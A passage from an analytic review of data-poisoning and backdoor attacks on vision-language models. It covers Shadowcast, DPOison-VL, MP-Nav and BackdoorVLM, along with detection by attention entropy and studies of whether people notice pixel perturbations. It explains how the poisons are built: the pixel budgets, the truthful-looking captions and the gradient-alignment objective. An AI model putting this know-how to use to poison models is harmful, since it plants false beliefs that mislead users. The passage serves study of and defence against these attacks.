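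Cleaning the images also restored part of what the model could learn. After treatment with DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and removes it with a generator, identification rose from 2.14% to as much as 28.15%. A stronger blur raised it to 32.4%, although Miao and colleagues noticed that the model then tended to repeat what it had memorised regardless of the picture. The protection also worked on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but the team made a separate set of altered photographs for each model, so someone posting a picture online would have to guess which model a stranger will tune.

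## Shadowcast: poisoning a vision-language model with truthful captions

The attacker in Shadowcast wants a model to learn a particular falsehood, whereas Miao and colleagues wanted to stop a model from learning who appears in a photograph. Xu and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 ordinary image descriptions and up to 200 altered photographs with accurate captions. Depending on the poisons, the tuned model called Donald Trump "Joe Biden", mistook one dashboard warning light for another, or described a hamburger and fries as healthy food.

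Xu and colleagues presented Shadowcast at NeurIPS 2024. One of them, Tom Goldstein, had also worked on Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope and Witches' Brew. Shadowcast takes its method of altering images almost directly from the earlier collision attacks, and most of what it adds is in the captions.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker can add a limited number of image-caption pairs to a developer's visual instruction tuning data, and can gather photographs of both concepts from the web. The attacker does not control the training or the finished model. As in any clean-label attack, every planted photograph must look harmless and match its caption.

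Most experiments use the grey-box setting, in which the attacker has the victim model's encoder. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the victim model and makes the poisons with a different open model. Xu and colleagues concede that the grey-box assumption is less realistic for closed commercial models, but point out that many applications use open models and encoders.

Shadowcast argues that poisoning a vision-language model gives an attacker three advantages at once: the attack affects ordinary users, people cannot see it in the training data, and the model's errors come as fluent prose. Poisoning an image classifier can only produce a wrong class, and the paper says that people can detect poisoned text for a language model by reading it. The comparison with text slightly overstates Shadowcast's advantage, since people read very little of a large training set.

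### Wrong names and wrong judgements

Xu and colleagues distinguish two goals. In a label attack, the model gives the wrong name, such as "Joe Biden" for an image of Trump. The attacks on classifiers caused the same kind of error, except that here the name appears inside a sentence.

In a persuasion attack, the destination concept is a description or an opinion, such as "healthy food rich in nutrients". The poisons are photographs of salads, fruit and similar meals, altered to have the features of hamburgers and fries. Their captions explain why the food is good for you. A reviewer would agree with the captions, because the visible food is healthy. The claim becomes false only when a user uploads a photograph of a hamburger and the model repeats what it learned about salads.

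An attacker could do the same to a classifier only if its list of classes included the desired opinion. A vision-language model writes free text, so the attacker can choose almost any opinion about a picture.

### Altering the image

Shadowcast uses the constrained objective described earlier. The attacker makes the poison's features as close as possible to those of the target image without changing any pixel value in the base image by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

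Shadowcast does not use the 30% overlay of the target that Poison Frogs needed when training updated the whole network. Training cannot undo the collision when the encoder is frozen, so the attacker has less need for visible traces of the target.

Xu and colleagues matched each poison to one target photograph, rather than surrounding a target with several poisons as Convex Polytope does. The target photographs never enter the training data. Making one poison took an average of 86 seconds on a single graphics card, or a little over an hour for 50.

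### Writing a caption that is true and useful

Besides fitting the visible picture, the caption must clearly state the destination concept, because tuning can connect the poison's features only with words in the caption.

Suppose a poison image shows a bowl of avocados and tomatoes but has the features of a hamburger. The caption "a bowl of avocados and tomatoes on a wooden table" is true, but training on it would teach the model to mention avocados when shown a hamburger, not to describe the hamburger as healthy. A caption that also describes the meal as healthy and mentions its fibre and vitamins is equally true, and it teaches the model the claim the attacker wants.

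Xu and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 to describe each base image and GPT-3.5 to rewrite the description to emphasise the destination concept. This kept the captions close to the pictures, though some are odd. One base image shows Biden in a military uniform with a sword, and its caption includes a comparison to Napoleon. The caption for a picture of children playing football includes the remark that the handbags and chairs nearby give them places to rest and store their belongings.

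A reviewer might find such captions clumsy but not false, and GPT-4 also wrote much of LLaVA's ordinary instruction data. The emphasis is easier to notice across the whole set of poisons, because 50 captions that praise every meal in similar words form a pattern. A reviewer who checks pairs individually would probably miss it, since one caption that praises a salad is unremarkable.

The poisoned model's answers repeat wording from the captions. The sample captions for Biden call him the current US president, and one mentions his suit and tie. When shown two photographs of Trump, a poisoned model identified him both times as "the current U.S. president Joe Biden" and added that he was wearing a suit and tie, so it had evidently learned a stock description along with the name.

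### Four tasks on LLaVA-1.5

Xu and colleagues collected more than 500 photographs of each concept through Google's image search and removed unsuitable ones by hand. For each original concept, they kept 200 photographs for testing and about 200 others to make poisons.

| Photographs used in the test | Visible subject of the poisons | Question | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | "Who is this person?" | Label |
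| Check-engine light | Low-fuel light | "What does this warning light mean?" | Label |
| Hamburgers and fries | Healthy food | "Is the food in the image healthy?" | Persuasion |
| Children playing video games | Children doing physical activities | "Is this activity good for physical health?" | Persuasion |

The researchers used the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5 and kept its vision encoder frozen. They tuned the language model with LoRA, which trains small sets of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The clean data were 3,500 detailed image descriptions previously used to fine-tune another model, MiniGPT-4. To these they added between 5 and 200 poisons. Training took one pass through the data in batches of 128, so a run with 50 poisons had only about 28 updates, with an average of about two poisons per batch.

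In both label attacks, 30 poisons produced a success rate above 60%. With more than 50, the rate exceeded 95% for Trump and 80% for the engine light. A rate near 80% on 200 test photographs has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the gap between the two tasks is probably real. A driver who believed the wrong answer about the engine light would fill the tank and keep driving with a possible engine fault.

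Fifty poisons were 1.4% of the size of this clean dataset. The same proportion of the 158,000 examples that Liu and colleagues made for the original LLaVA would be about 2,260 poisons. Xu and colleagues varied the number of poisons but not the amount of clean data, so we can't tell from their results whether an attacker needs a fixed number or a fixed share. The difference greatly affects how practical the attack is against bigger datasets.

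Scores on two general tests of visual question answering, GQA and VizWiz, barely changed, so developers who rely on such tests would have no warning of the attack. But stable scores are weak evidence that the attack is selective, because these tests probably include few photographs of politicians. The attack tests don't measure selectivity either, because they used only photographs of the original concept. A model that called every man in a suit "Joe Biden" would have scored 100% on the photographs of Trump.

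Xu and colleagues also report that both persuasion attacks succeeded, which they measured by asking GPT-3.5 whether each answer called the food or activity healthy. The clean model already called gaming healthy for about half of the test photographs, so the poisons could raise that rate by at most about 50 percentage points. They interpret the 50% as a neutral initial position, but it could equally mean that the model had no stable view and answered according to details of each photograph.

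They repeated all four attacks on MiniGPT-v2, again making the poisons with the victim's own encoder. About 50 poisons raised the success rate above 50%, and the benchmark scores again stayed level.

### Misreading the picture or misjudging it

The sample answers suggest that a persuasion attack can work in two ways. In one, the poisoned model misidentifies what is in the image, much as in a label attack, and bases its answer on that mistake. Given a photograph of a hamburger and fries, which the clean model described correctly, a poisoned model said the food was healthy because it included fresh vegetables such as broccoli.

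For one photograph of a girl playing a video game, the poisoned model correctly identified the activity and generated an argument that gaming improves hand-eye coordination and reflexes. For another, it described the girl as playing with a toy, perhaps a toy car, and generated praise for the exercise.

An answer is more likely to mislead users when it describes the picture correctly. Users can see that their hamburger has no broccoli, but they can't check a claim about reflexes against a photograph of a gamer. At least in Shadowcast as published, the attacker does not choose which kind of answer the model gives, because training links the features of a hamburger to everything in the salad captions, including the vegetables.

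### What the human study tested

The human study in Shadowcast did not test the paper's claim that the attack is stealthy, meaning that people can't tell its poison images from clean ones. Eleven participants completed 18 surveys between them, each with 30 model answers to questions about unaltered photographs of hamburgers or of children playing video games. The answers came from three versions of LLaVA-1.5: a clean one, one trained with 50 poison samples and one trained with 100. No participant had to pick out a poison image or decide whether a training pair looked suspicious.

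Participants judged whether each answer expressed the attacker's chosen opinion and rated its coherence and its relevance to the photograph from 1 to 5. Their yes-or-no judgements matched GPT-3.5's for 99% of 270 answers in each task, so the automatic scoring of the persuasion attacks seems reliable. The poisoned models' answers were about as coherent as the clean model's. Relevance fell slightly in the hamburger task, possibly because some answers described vegetables that were not in the photograph.

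The study also did not measure whether reading the answers changed what participants believed about hamburgers or gaming. The researchers told participants in the survey's title that they were evaluating poisoned models, and instructed them to disregard whether the health claims were correct. Participants were supposed to give a high relevance score to an answer that called junk food healthy because it contained cucumber, if the picture showed cucumber. The study shows only that the answers read well and mostly fit the pictures, although Xu and colleagues write that it shows the answers "subtly misleading users".

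The evidence for stealth is therefore the limit of 8/255 and a handful of examples in the appendix, printed beside the clean originals. Xu and colleagues call the two versions "almost indistinguishable". A few small reproductions chosen by the attack's inventors can't show how often reviewers would notice something wrong, even though differences are easier to find side by side than in the altered version alone, which is all a reviewer sees. Shafahi and colleagues left the same question open when they judged their frog images by eye.

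### Other encoders, and a comparison the experiments lack

Xu and colleagues also made poisons with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose vision encoders differ from LLaVA-1.5's. These poisons worked less well on LLaVA-1.5, but adding more of them generally still raised the success rate. The attack remained effective on all four tasks when training included random cropping and resizing, and on three of the four when the developer compressed every training image as a JPEG. It also worked with three different wordings of each question.

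The transfer between encoders is surprising because collisions transferred badly in the classifier tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Xu and colleagues attribute their better result to the fact that adversarial images are known to tend to fool several vision networks.

The captions may also have contributed. Adding 50 photographs of Biden captioned with his name to a small tuning set could make a model more likely to output "Joe Biden" for any older man in a suit, even without altered pixels. Similarly, 50 captions praising meals could make it more likely to describe any food as healthy. Xu and colleagues compare their poisoned models with a model trained on clean data alone, which doesn't rule this out. A better baseline would be a model trained on the same photographs and captions without the pixel changes. The difference between that model and the poisoned one would be the effect of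 the collision.

This matters most for the black-box results and the persuasion attacks. In the black-box tests, the features probably match less closely, so other effects could account for more of the success. In the persuasion attacks, an attack can succeed if the model just answers yes to a yes-or-no question. The Trump result with LLaVA-1.5's own encoder is harder to explain by the captions alone, because the model had to stop naming a man it could otherwise identify.

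### Choosing concepts that are easy to confuse

Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *MP-Nav*, argue that existing attacks on vision-language models lose much of their effect by choosing concepts and examples at random. Many clean examples can then dilute the poisons until the attack fails. Their method finds two concepts with similar meanings, then selects "robust instances", examples that should keep their effect during training. They applied it to Shadowcast and to AtoB, another poisoning attack, and report significantly stronger attacks on image retrieval and visual question answering, with little harm to the models' general performance.

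Similar concepts probably help because their features start closer together. A budget of 8/255 can then close more of the gap between the base image and the target, and training has less to change. If so, Xu and colleagues had already benefited from this in their label attacks. Trump and Biden are both older American presidents who usually wear suits in news photos, and the two warning lights are both small dashboard symbols. The criticism that existing attacks choose concepts at random is only partly true of Shadowcast, because Xu and colleagues chose their four pairs by hand and matched only the individual photographs at random.

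It also means that the 95% result for Trump and Biden may not hold for arbitrary pairs. An attacker who wanted a model to mistake a bicycle for a cathedral might need many more poisons. This is only mildly reassuring, because confusing similar things is often more dangerous. The plain-language summary of *MP-Nav* gives the example of a model that mistakes one type of medicine for another. Users could easily miss that error, though they would notice a bicycle labeled as a cathedral at once.

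### Later tests on other models

Other researchers have since used Shadowcast as a baseline attack and reported success rates from zero to over 80%. Their tests changed the attack or the training, so their results are hard to compare with the original ones.

Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report the high success rates in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, but they tested a different attack, using Shadowcast's pixel changes as a backdoor trigger. In their main test, they altered the images the model received after training and counted a success when its output contained a preset phrase, whereas a Shadowcast attacker never alters the user's image. Shen, Lyu and colleagues also trained only the connector, while Xu and colleagues had tuned the language model.

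In a further test, they left the images unaltered but replaced "dog" with "cat" in the training data. They then checked how often the model stopped using the word "cat" for photographs in which a clean model had identified a cat.

| Training data in the tests by Shen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, altered test images | BLIP-2, altered test images | LLaVA-1.5, unaltered photographs of cats | Clean LLaVA-1.5, same photographs of cats |
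|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 84.1% | 83.7% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Flickr30k | 85.5% | 82.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| COCO | 88.6% | 83.3% | 21.0% | 0.0% |

The low figures for unaltered photographs do not necessarily contradict Xu and colleagues. The test measured whether the model stopped calling cats cats, but replacing "dog" with "cat" mainly teaches it to call dogs cats. The replacement also meant that the captions were no longer truthful. Even the 21% on COCO may not reflect confusion between animals, because a caption counted as a success whenever it lacked the word "cat", and Shen and colleagues found that the older attacks mostly made the model use a synonym or leave the animal out.

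The same caution applies to their test of a defence, in which an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds an image) cleaned the pictures before they reached the model. This stopped all the attacks that relied on altered test images. It would not stop the original Shadowcast, because the user's photograph is unaltered in that attack. A developer would have to clean the training images instead.

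*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of twelve attacks, reports Shadowcast's worst result, a 0.0% success rate on the 7-billion-weight versions of both LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL. The training data contained about 20,000 clean examples and about 200 poisons, or roughly 1%. The encoder stayed frozen, as in the original experiments, but training updated all the weights of the connector and language model. Under the same conditions, an attack that blended a visible trigger image into the pictures made the model substitute one concept for another in 70.2% of tests on LLaVA-1.5 and 36.3% on Qwen2.5-VL.

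Dilution by clean examples of the original concept is a more plausible explanation for the benchmark's zero success rate than a shortage of poisons. In the original experiments, 30 poisons (0.9%) produced success rates above 60%, and the benchmark used a similar share and a larger number. The benchmark drew its clean data from COCO captions, questions about photographs and LLaVA's instruction data, which contain thousands of everyday objects with correct descriptions. If the original concept was one of those objects, the model would have kept learning its right name from the clean examples. Fowl and colleagues saw clean images outweigh poisons in this way on CIFAR-10. In contrast, the 3,500 descriptions that Xu and colleagues used presumably covered few photographs of Trump, if any.

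The benchmark's scoring may also partly explain Shadowcast's zero. That score appears in the column for inputs that carry a trigger, which makes it hard to interpret because Shadowcast doesn't use one. Combining the Trump and Biden poisons with the benchmark's training data and testing on ordinary photographs of Trump would help separate these explanations.

There is therefore little evidence that Shadowcast works on current models. The best results come from LLaVA-1.5 and other models of its generation, with small tuning sets. Jian and Yang reused the photographs of Trump and Biden on the newer Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but they were testing their own attack on preference training. The benchmark found no effect on Qwen2.5-VL, but LLaVA-1.5 also scored zero under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show that newer encoders resist collisions.

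### Looking for traces in the finished model

Someone who downloads a tuned model usually can't inspect its training data, and Shadowcast has no trigger to search for. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for signs of poisoning in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word.

Their method, EntropyScan, gives a small set of ordinary images to the suspect model and to the official release from which it came. In the first layer of the language model, it measures how attention spreads over the squares of each image. With pⱼ for the share of the image's attention that goes to square j, the measure is the Tsallis entropy,

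H = (1 − Σⱼ pⱼᵠ) / (q − 1),

where q is a number that Ge and colleagues choose to make the measure sensitive to small irregularities. Take q = 2 and an image with four squares. If each square gets a quarter of the attention, H = 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. If one square gets all of it, H = 0.

The method then measures how far each result is from the official model's average, in units of that model's usual variation between images. It flags the suspect model if these distances separate the two models clearly enough. Ge and colleagues found that models poisoned with Shadowcast differed most from clean ones in the first layer, even on harmless images. Across three attacks and two kinds of model, LLaVA and Otter, the method's F1 score, which falls with both missed poisonings and false alarms, averaged 98.5%. Checking one model took about four seconds.

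The result suggests that poisoning can change a model more broadly than the benchmark scores of Xu and colleagues show. A model can answer general questions as well as before while distributing its attention differently. But the method needs a trustworthy official version with the same design for comparison. It suits someone checking a third party's adaptation of LLaVA much better than a company whose own first release may have been trained on poisoned data, because that company has no clean model to use as a reference.

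## DPOison-VL: a 2026 test in which feature collision did poorly

Shadowcast poisons the stage of training in which a model learns to copy good answers. In October 2026, Jian and Yang tried feature collision at a later stage, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers, and it mostly failed. On Shadowcast's photographs of Trump and Biden, feature collision made the model call Trump "Biden" in 12.5% of tests, compared with over 95% in the original experiments. Jian and Yang's own attack, DPOison-VL, kept to the same limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel and succeeded in 79.8% of tests.

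### Learning from pairs of answers

After instruction tuning, developers often train a model on preferences, for example to stop it from describing objects that are not in the picture. Each training example contains an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one. Older methods first train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips both steps and trains the model on the pairs directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable.

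DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this training, called the reference model. With p for the model's probability of an answer and p₀ for the reference model's, it calculates

m = log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))

and minimises −log σ(βm). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and β is a constant that the developer chooses.

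At first the two models are identical, so m = 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, m rises to log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the value in Jian and Yang's experiments, the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends on how much the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has changed since training began, not on how probable either answer is.

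### Correct preferences, altered pixels

Earlier attacks on preference training all targeted text-only models. They mostly swapped the better and worse answers or planted bad pairs, changes that a careful reader could catch. Jian and Yang change only the image. One of their poisons might pair an image that shows Biden with the question "Who is this person?" and rank an answer that names Biden above one that names Trump. An honest annotator would agree with that ranking.

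The victim model generated both answers. Jian and Yang sampled 16 answers for each photograph and kept the unambiguous ones. The better answer describes a photograph of Biden, and the worse answer is one the model gave for a photograph of Trump.

DPOison-VL includes two more tasks built from Visual Genome, a public collection of annotated photographs. In one, altered pictures of blue cars are meant to make the model call red cars blue. In the other, altered pictures of green traffic lights are meant to make it call red lights green, which could be dangerous if a driver or vehicle relied on the answer.

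The clean training data contained 12,283 preference pairs, so a poison rate of 2% means about 246 poisoned pairs and 5% means about 614. One altered photograph can appear in several pairs with different answers.

Jian and Yang assume the attacker has the weights of the whole model before preference training. That is realistic for an open model, but Xu and colleagues needed only the vision encoder.

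### Aiming at the update instead of the features

Like Witches' Brew, DPOison-VL searches for pixel changes that make training on the photograph of Biden push the model's weights in the direction the attacker wants. It does not search for changes that would give the photograph the features of Trump.

Jian and Yang measure the attack's success with a preference margin. For each ordinary photograph of Trump, they subtract the model's score for the answer "Biden" from its score for the correct answer, then average the results. The scores are log-probabilities adjusted for the length of the answer. A negative margin means that, on average, the model scores "Biden" higher than the correct answer.

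The attacker wants to minimise the margin after training. Jian and Yang approximate training by a single gradient step from the initial weights. If g is the gradient of the margin, h is the gradient of the DPO loss on the poisons, and η is the step size, the poisons change the margin by about −η(g · h).

Suppose the model had only two weights and g = (2, 1). A poison with h = (1, 0.5) and a step of 0.1 would change the margin by −0.1 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) = −0.25. A poison with h = (−1, 2) would not change it, because the two gradients are at right angles. The attacker therefore solves

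minimise −cos(g, h) + λ Σⱼ ‖δⱼ‖₂²,

where δⱼ is the change to the j-th image and the second term discourages large changes.

A perfect feature collision would also produce a useful gradient, but gradient alignment allows other solutions, including images whose features do not resemble Trump's at all.

For each task, Jian and Yang made between 1,090 and 1,195 candidate pairs, ranked them by how much each should lower the margin, and used the highest-ranked ones. Choosing candidates at random instead lowered the success rate by only 6 or 7 percentage points, so most of the effect came from the pixel changes.

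The DPOison-VL paper also proves that the average preference will reverse if the gradients are sufficiently aligned at the start. The required alignment includes a penalty for weight drift during training, which grows with the number of steps. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, so it explains the results without guaranteeing them. In a check on the car task, the highest-ranked poisons kept the margin lower than randomly chosen ones did throughout three passes through the data.

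### The comparison on Qwen3-VL-2B

Jian and Yang compared the attacks on the 2-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL. Each cell below lists the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered photographs of Biden, blue cars or green lights that the model still identifies correctly.

| Method | Trump called Biden, 2% poison | Red car called blue, 5% poison | Red light called green, 2% poison |
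|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0.0% / 88.5% | 0.5% / 90.0% | 1.0% / 90.2% |
| Random pixel changes | 2.5% / 86.2% | 0.0% / 97.5% | 1.0% / 92.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% / 86.0% | 1.8% / 97.0% | 2.2% / 94.5% |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8% / 86.0% | 66.5% / 97.8% | 98.0% / 97.2% |
| Preferences swapped on unaltered target photographs | 83.8% / 84.8% | 64.0% / 91.8% | 98.5% / 97.2% |

Each figure is the average of three training runs, all tested on the same 200 photographs. With that many photographs, a rate of 12.5% has a standard error of a little over two percentage points. Feature collision therefore probably had some effect on the identification of Trump, but its results for cars and traffic lights are hard to distinguish from those of random changes.

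The row for random changes provides a comparison that the Shadowcast experiments lacked. Poisons with random changes also have truthful answers, but they hardly ever made the model misidentify the target. So the text alone cannot explain DPOison-VL's success, at least in this setting.

Clean accuracy does not answer the question about selectivity that Shadowcast left open, because a model that called every car blue would score 100% on both measures. Scores on VizWiz and GQA again barely changed, which makes this failure less likely, but testing the model on photographs of white or green cars would have checked for it directly.

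The scoring looks sound. GPT-6-luna judged whether each answer assigned the attacker's choice to the main person or object. Jian and Yang also read the DPOison-VL answers themselves and got success rates within 2.5 percentage points of the automatic ones.

DPOison-VL also worked on the Shadowcast task of presenting junk food as healthy. With 2% poison, it succeeded 97.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 48.5% on InternVL3.5-8B, a model from another developer. Compressing the poisons as JPEGs before training kept success low on the car task, but larger numbers of poisons still succeeded often on the other two main tasks. Jian and Yang did not report results for feature collision under any of these conditions.

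### Poisons made for one model and used on another

DPOison-VL was much less effective when the attacker made the poisons with a different model from the one trained on them. Jian and Yang made poisons with Qwen3-VL-2B and used them to train three other models. They also trained each model on the same pairs with the original pixels. The table gives the success rate with altered pixels, then with original pixels.

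| Victim model | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0% / 0.0% | 15.0% / 0.5% | 42.0% / 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5% / 0.5% | 18.5% / 0.0% | 41.0% / 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5% / 0.5% | 15.5% / 0.0% | 59.0% / 0.5% |

The pixel changes clearly caused these errors, but outside the traffic-light task the error rates are about as low as the 12.5% for feature collision. The Trump results for InternVL are also hard to interpret because those models tend to refuse to identify people. Before preference training, InternVL3.5-8B did not identify Biden in any test photograph.

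Poisons made with the small Qwen model transferred no better to the larger Qwen model than to InternVL. One reason may be that the two Qwen models use different encoders. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, both encoders are versions of SigLIP-2, which is trained on images and text, but the 2-billion-parameter model uses a smaller version than the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Was the meaning of the answers too fine?

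Jian and Yang suggest, in one sentence, that feature collision did poorly because the meaning of responses is finer-grained than classification labels. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about backdoor attacks. They argue that captioning and answering questions require richer information than classification, and that poisons made by matching features in a substitute network often fail to carry it. In their tests, five attacks designed for image or video classifiers succeeded less than 15% of the time on four vision-language models.

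The argument doesn't fit Jian and Yang's own tasks well. "Red" and "blue" are about as coarse as class labels, yet feature collision did worse on colours than on faces. The answers were whole sentences with other details, but success depended only on the name or the colour.

The last row of the comparison table is stronger evidence against this explanation. With a perfect collision, the language model would receive Trump's features together with a preference for "Biden". Swapping the preference on a real photograph of Trump gives it the same combination. Swapped preferences succeeded in 64.0% to 98.5% of tests, so a near-perfect collision should have come close to those rates, however detailed the answers were.

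The swapped pairs worked under the same conditions, so preference training can teach the false association. This also makes it unlikely that there were too few poisons or that the clean pairs outweighed them. More likely, the language model could still tell the altered photographs of Biden from real photographs of Trump.

### The training objective

Preference training could still make an imperfect match less effective than it would be in ordinary tuning. In ordinary tuning, the model learns to copy answers, and those to which it gives a low probability tend to change it most. For a photograph of Biden, the answer "Biden" has a low probability only if the collision has worked, so the best poisons should have the most influence. DPO starts by giving every pair the same weight, including poisons that the model still recognises as Biden. This might weaken the signal, but nobody has measured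 by how much.

The two experiments also differed in their clean data and training speed, so comparing 95% with 12.5% does not isolate the effect of the objective.

### The encoder and its connector

Qwen3-VL passes several sets of image features to its language model, while LLaVA-1.5 passes only one, so a poor match can show up in more places in Qwen3-VL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a design called DeepStack, which also takes features from three levels inside the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model.

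An attacker who matched only the encoder's final output could leave traces of Biden in the other features. The language model would then receive conflicting information and might learn to rely on those traces. A real photograph of Trump lacks them, so the false association would not carry over to it. Gradient alignment avoids this problem because it accounts for every route from the pixels to the answer.

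This explanation is only an inference. Jian and Yang say that their baseline matched features from the visual encoder, but they do not say which features or how close the match was. Training could also have undone the collisions by changing the encoder, as it did in Poison Frogs, although the layers they list as trainable appear to belong to the language model.

### A baseline run by a rival attack's inventors

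Jian and Yang tested feature collision as a comparison method, on one small model. They had more reason to tune their own attack carefully than to get the best from an older one. Even a test done in good faith could understate how well feature collision works, since a method built for LLaVA-1.5 may need changes before it works on a different design.

Results for Shadowcast already vary widely between teams. On Qwen2.5-VL, it scored zero in *BackdoorVLM*, but Guo and colleagues report success rates of 57.3% for captions and 65.0% for questions. The tests differed a good deal. *BackdoorVLM* tried to make the model call cars "bananas", and it attributes the zero to Shadowcast being designed for similar concepts. Guo and colleagues tried to make the model call people "dogs" when the test image contained a trigger.

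Dissimilar concepts cannot explain the failure here, because a red car and a blue car are both cars. But Shadowcast is not the only attack whose results differ between teams, so one low score for another team's attack is weak evidence about that attack. Guo and colleagues report success rates above 80% for CBV, whereas Li and colleagues measured 4.4% in their TraceGuard tests, with no defence in place.

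### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An independent team could test the explanations by changing one condition at a time while keeping the same photographs of Trump and Biden. It should first measure how close the poisons come to their targets in every set of features that the language model receives.

| Change to the experiment | What a much higher success rate would suggest |
|---|---|
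| Replace the full-sentence answers with the single words "Biden" and "Trump" | The detailed meaning of the responses was the obstacle |
| Tune Qwen3-VL-2B on the same poisons with the better answers only | Preference training was the obstacle |
| Use DPO on LLaVA-1.5, with collisions made for its encoder | Qwen's encoder or connector was the obstacle |
| Give Qwen's language model the exact features of the target photographs during training | The pixel changes had not matched the features closely enough |

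The last test would show what a perfect collision could achieve, although it would not be a real attack, because an attacker can change only the pixels. Jian and Yang's results with swapped preferences suggest that such a collision could achieve a great deal. For now, their comparison supports only the conclusion that matching features, as they implemented it, was not enough to redirect preference training in Qwen3-VL-2B.

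## Experiments on people: do small perturbations affect what humans see?

Jian and Yang, like Xu and colleagues before them, assume that an annotator will see only Biden in an altered photograph of him. Neither team tested this on annotators. Other researchers have tested people on other kinds of altered images, and their results depended heavily on the question they asked.

"Imperceptible" can mean that people can't tell an altered image from an unaltered one, that they still name its subject correctly, or that the alteration doesn't influence their judgment at all. An attacker who gives a poison a truthful caption only needs people to name the subject correctly, because they will then accept the caption. The attacker is safer if people also don't notice the alteration. A slight influence on their judgment hardly matters if they still name the subject correctly.

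In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) altered handwritten digits by turning selected pixels up to full brightness, 32 out of 784 on average. They asked 349 people online which digit they saw. The participants correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of the altered ones, as long as no more than about 14% of the pixels had changed. Papernot and colleagues concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation". But they had tested only whether people could recognize the digits, not whether they noticed the changes, and stray bright dots on a dark background are easy to see.

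### Can people spot the alteration?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people could tell that images had been altered. Each of their 330 participants judged 50 pictures of birds, which were ten photographs shown in their original form and with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps per pixel value. The largest of these limits is the 8/255 used in Shadowcast. Participants recognized more than 80% of the images with changes of up to 8 steps as altered, and more than half of those with changes of up to 4 steps. They did poorly at 1 and 2 steps.

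This result counts against the description of Shadowcast's poisons as "almost indistinguishable" from the originals, at least for people who know what to look for. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants an unaltered image and one altered by 8 steps. Someone who answered "altered" every time would have caught every alteration and been right about four-fifths of the pictures, so the detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms on the originals. The changes were also meant to make bird classifiers fail, and changes made to match features in CLIP may look different.

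A more recent experiment, on poisoned training images, had the opposite result. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) told 20 people what backdoor triggers typically look like, then asked them to pick out the one poisoned image in each group of five. They chose wrongly 80.22% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from guessing.

These poisons were not feature collisions, however. The attack plants a trigger in an image classifier by changing the compressed version of an image inside Stable Diffusion, which then generates the finished picture from it. The researchers point out that this last stage makes the trigger less visible. In a feature collision, the attacker changes the pixels of a finished photograph directly, so no later stage hides the changes.

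People also did badly in a test on faces, even though the changes could be larger than 8 steps. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), online workers saw single portraits and chose between "altered", "not altered" and "can't tell". Eleven workers judged each portrait. For one attack, their most common answer was right 47% of the time with limits of 10 and 12 steps, and 64% with a limit of 16. Workers had first seen an example of an altered face with a limit of 50, so they may have been looking for much more obvious changes.

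Viewers can compare an altered image with the original more easily when the two are side by side. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people rated such pairs as 1 (no perceptible difference), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for perturbation limits of up to 8 steps and rose above 2.5 for 16 and 32. Some viewers may have seen the change even when the average was below 2, since an average of 1.5 could mean that half of them did.

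When a perturbation is small enough, people can't reliably detect it even by comparing images directly. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, showed people images one after the other and asked whether they differed. For a very small perturbation, people were right 51% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

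People looking for an alteration of 8 steps sometimes see it, and how often they do seems to depend on the picture, the method of altering it and the examples they have seen. Together, these studies don't give a single limit below which changes are invisible.

### Brief displays

In the first experiments on whether perturbations bias people's judgment, participants saw each image only briefly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some of the cat photographs so that ten networks would classify them as dogs, and did the reverse with some of the dog photographs. They allowed changes of up to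 32 steps, four times Shadowcast's limit, and expected the changes to be visible.

Any noise of that size might cause mistakes, so the researchers also added the same perturbations upside down. This kept the amount of noise the same but almost entirely removed its effect on the networks. People made more mistakes when the perturbations were the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported the experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

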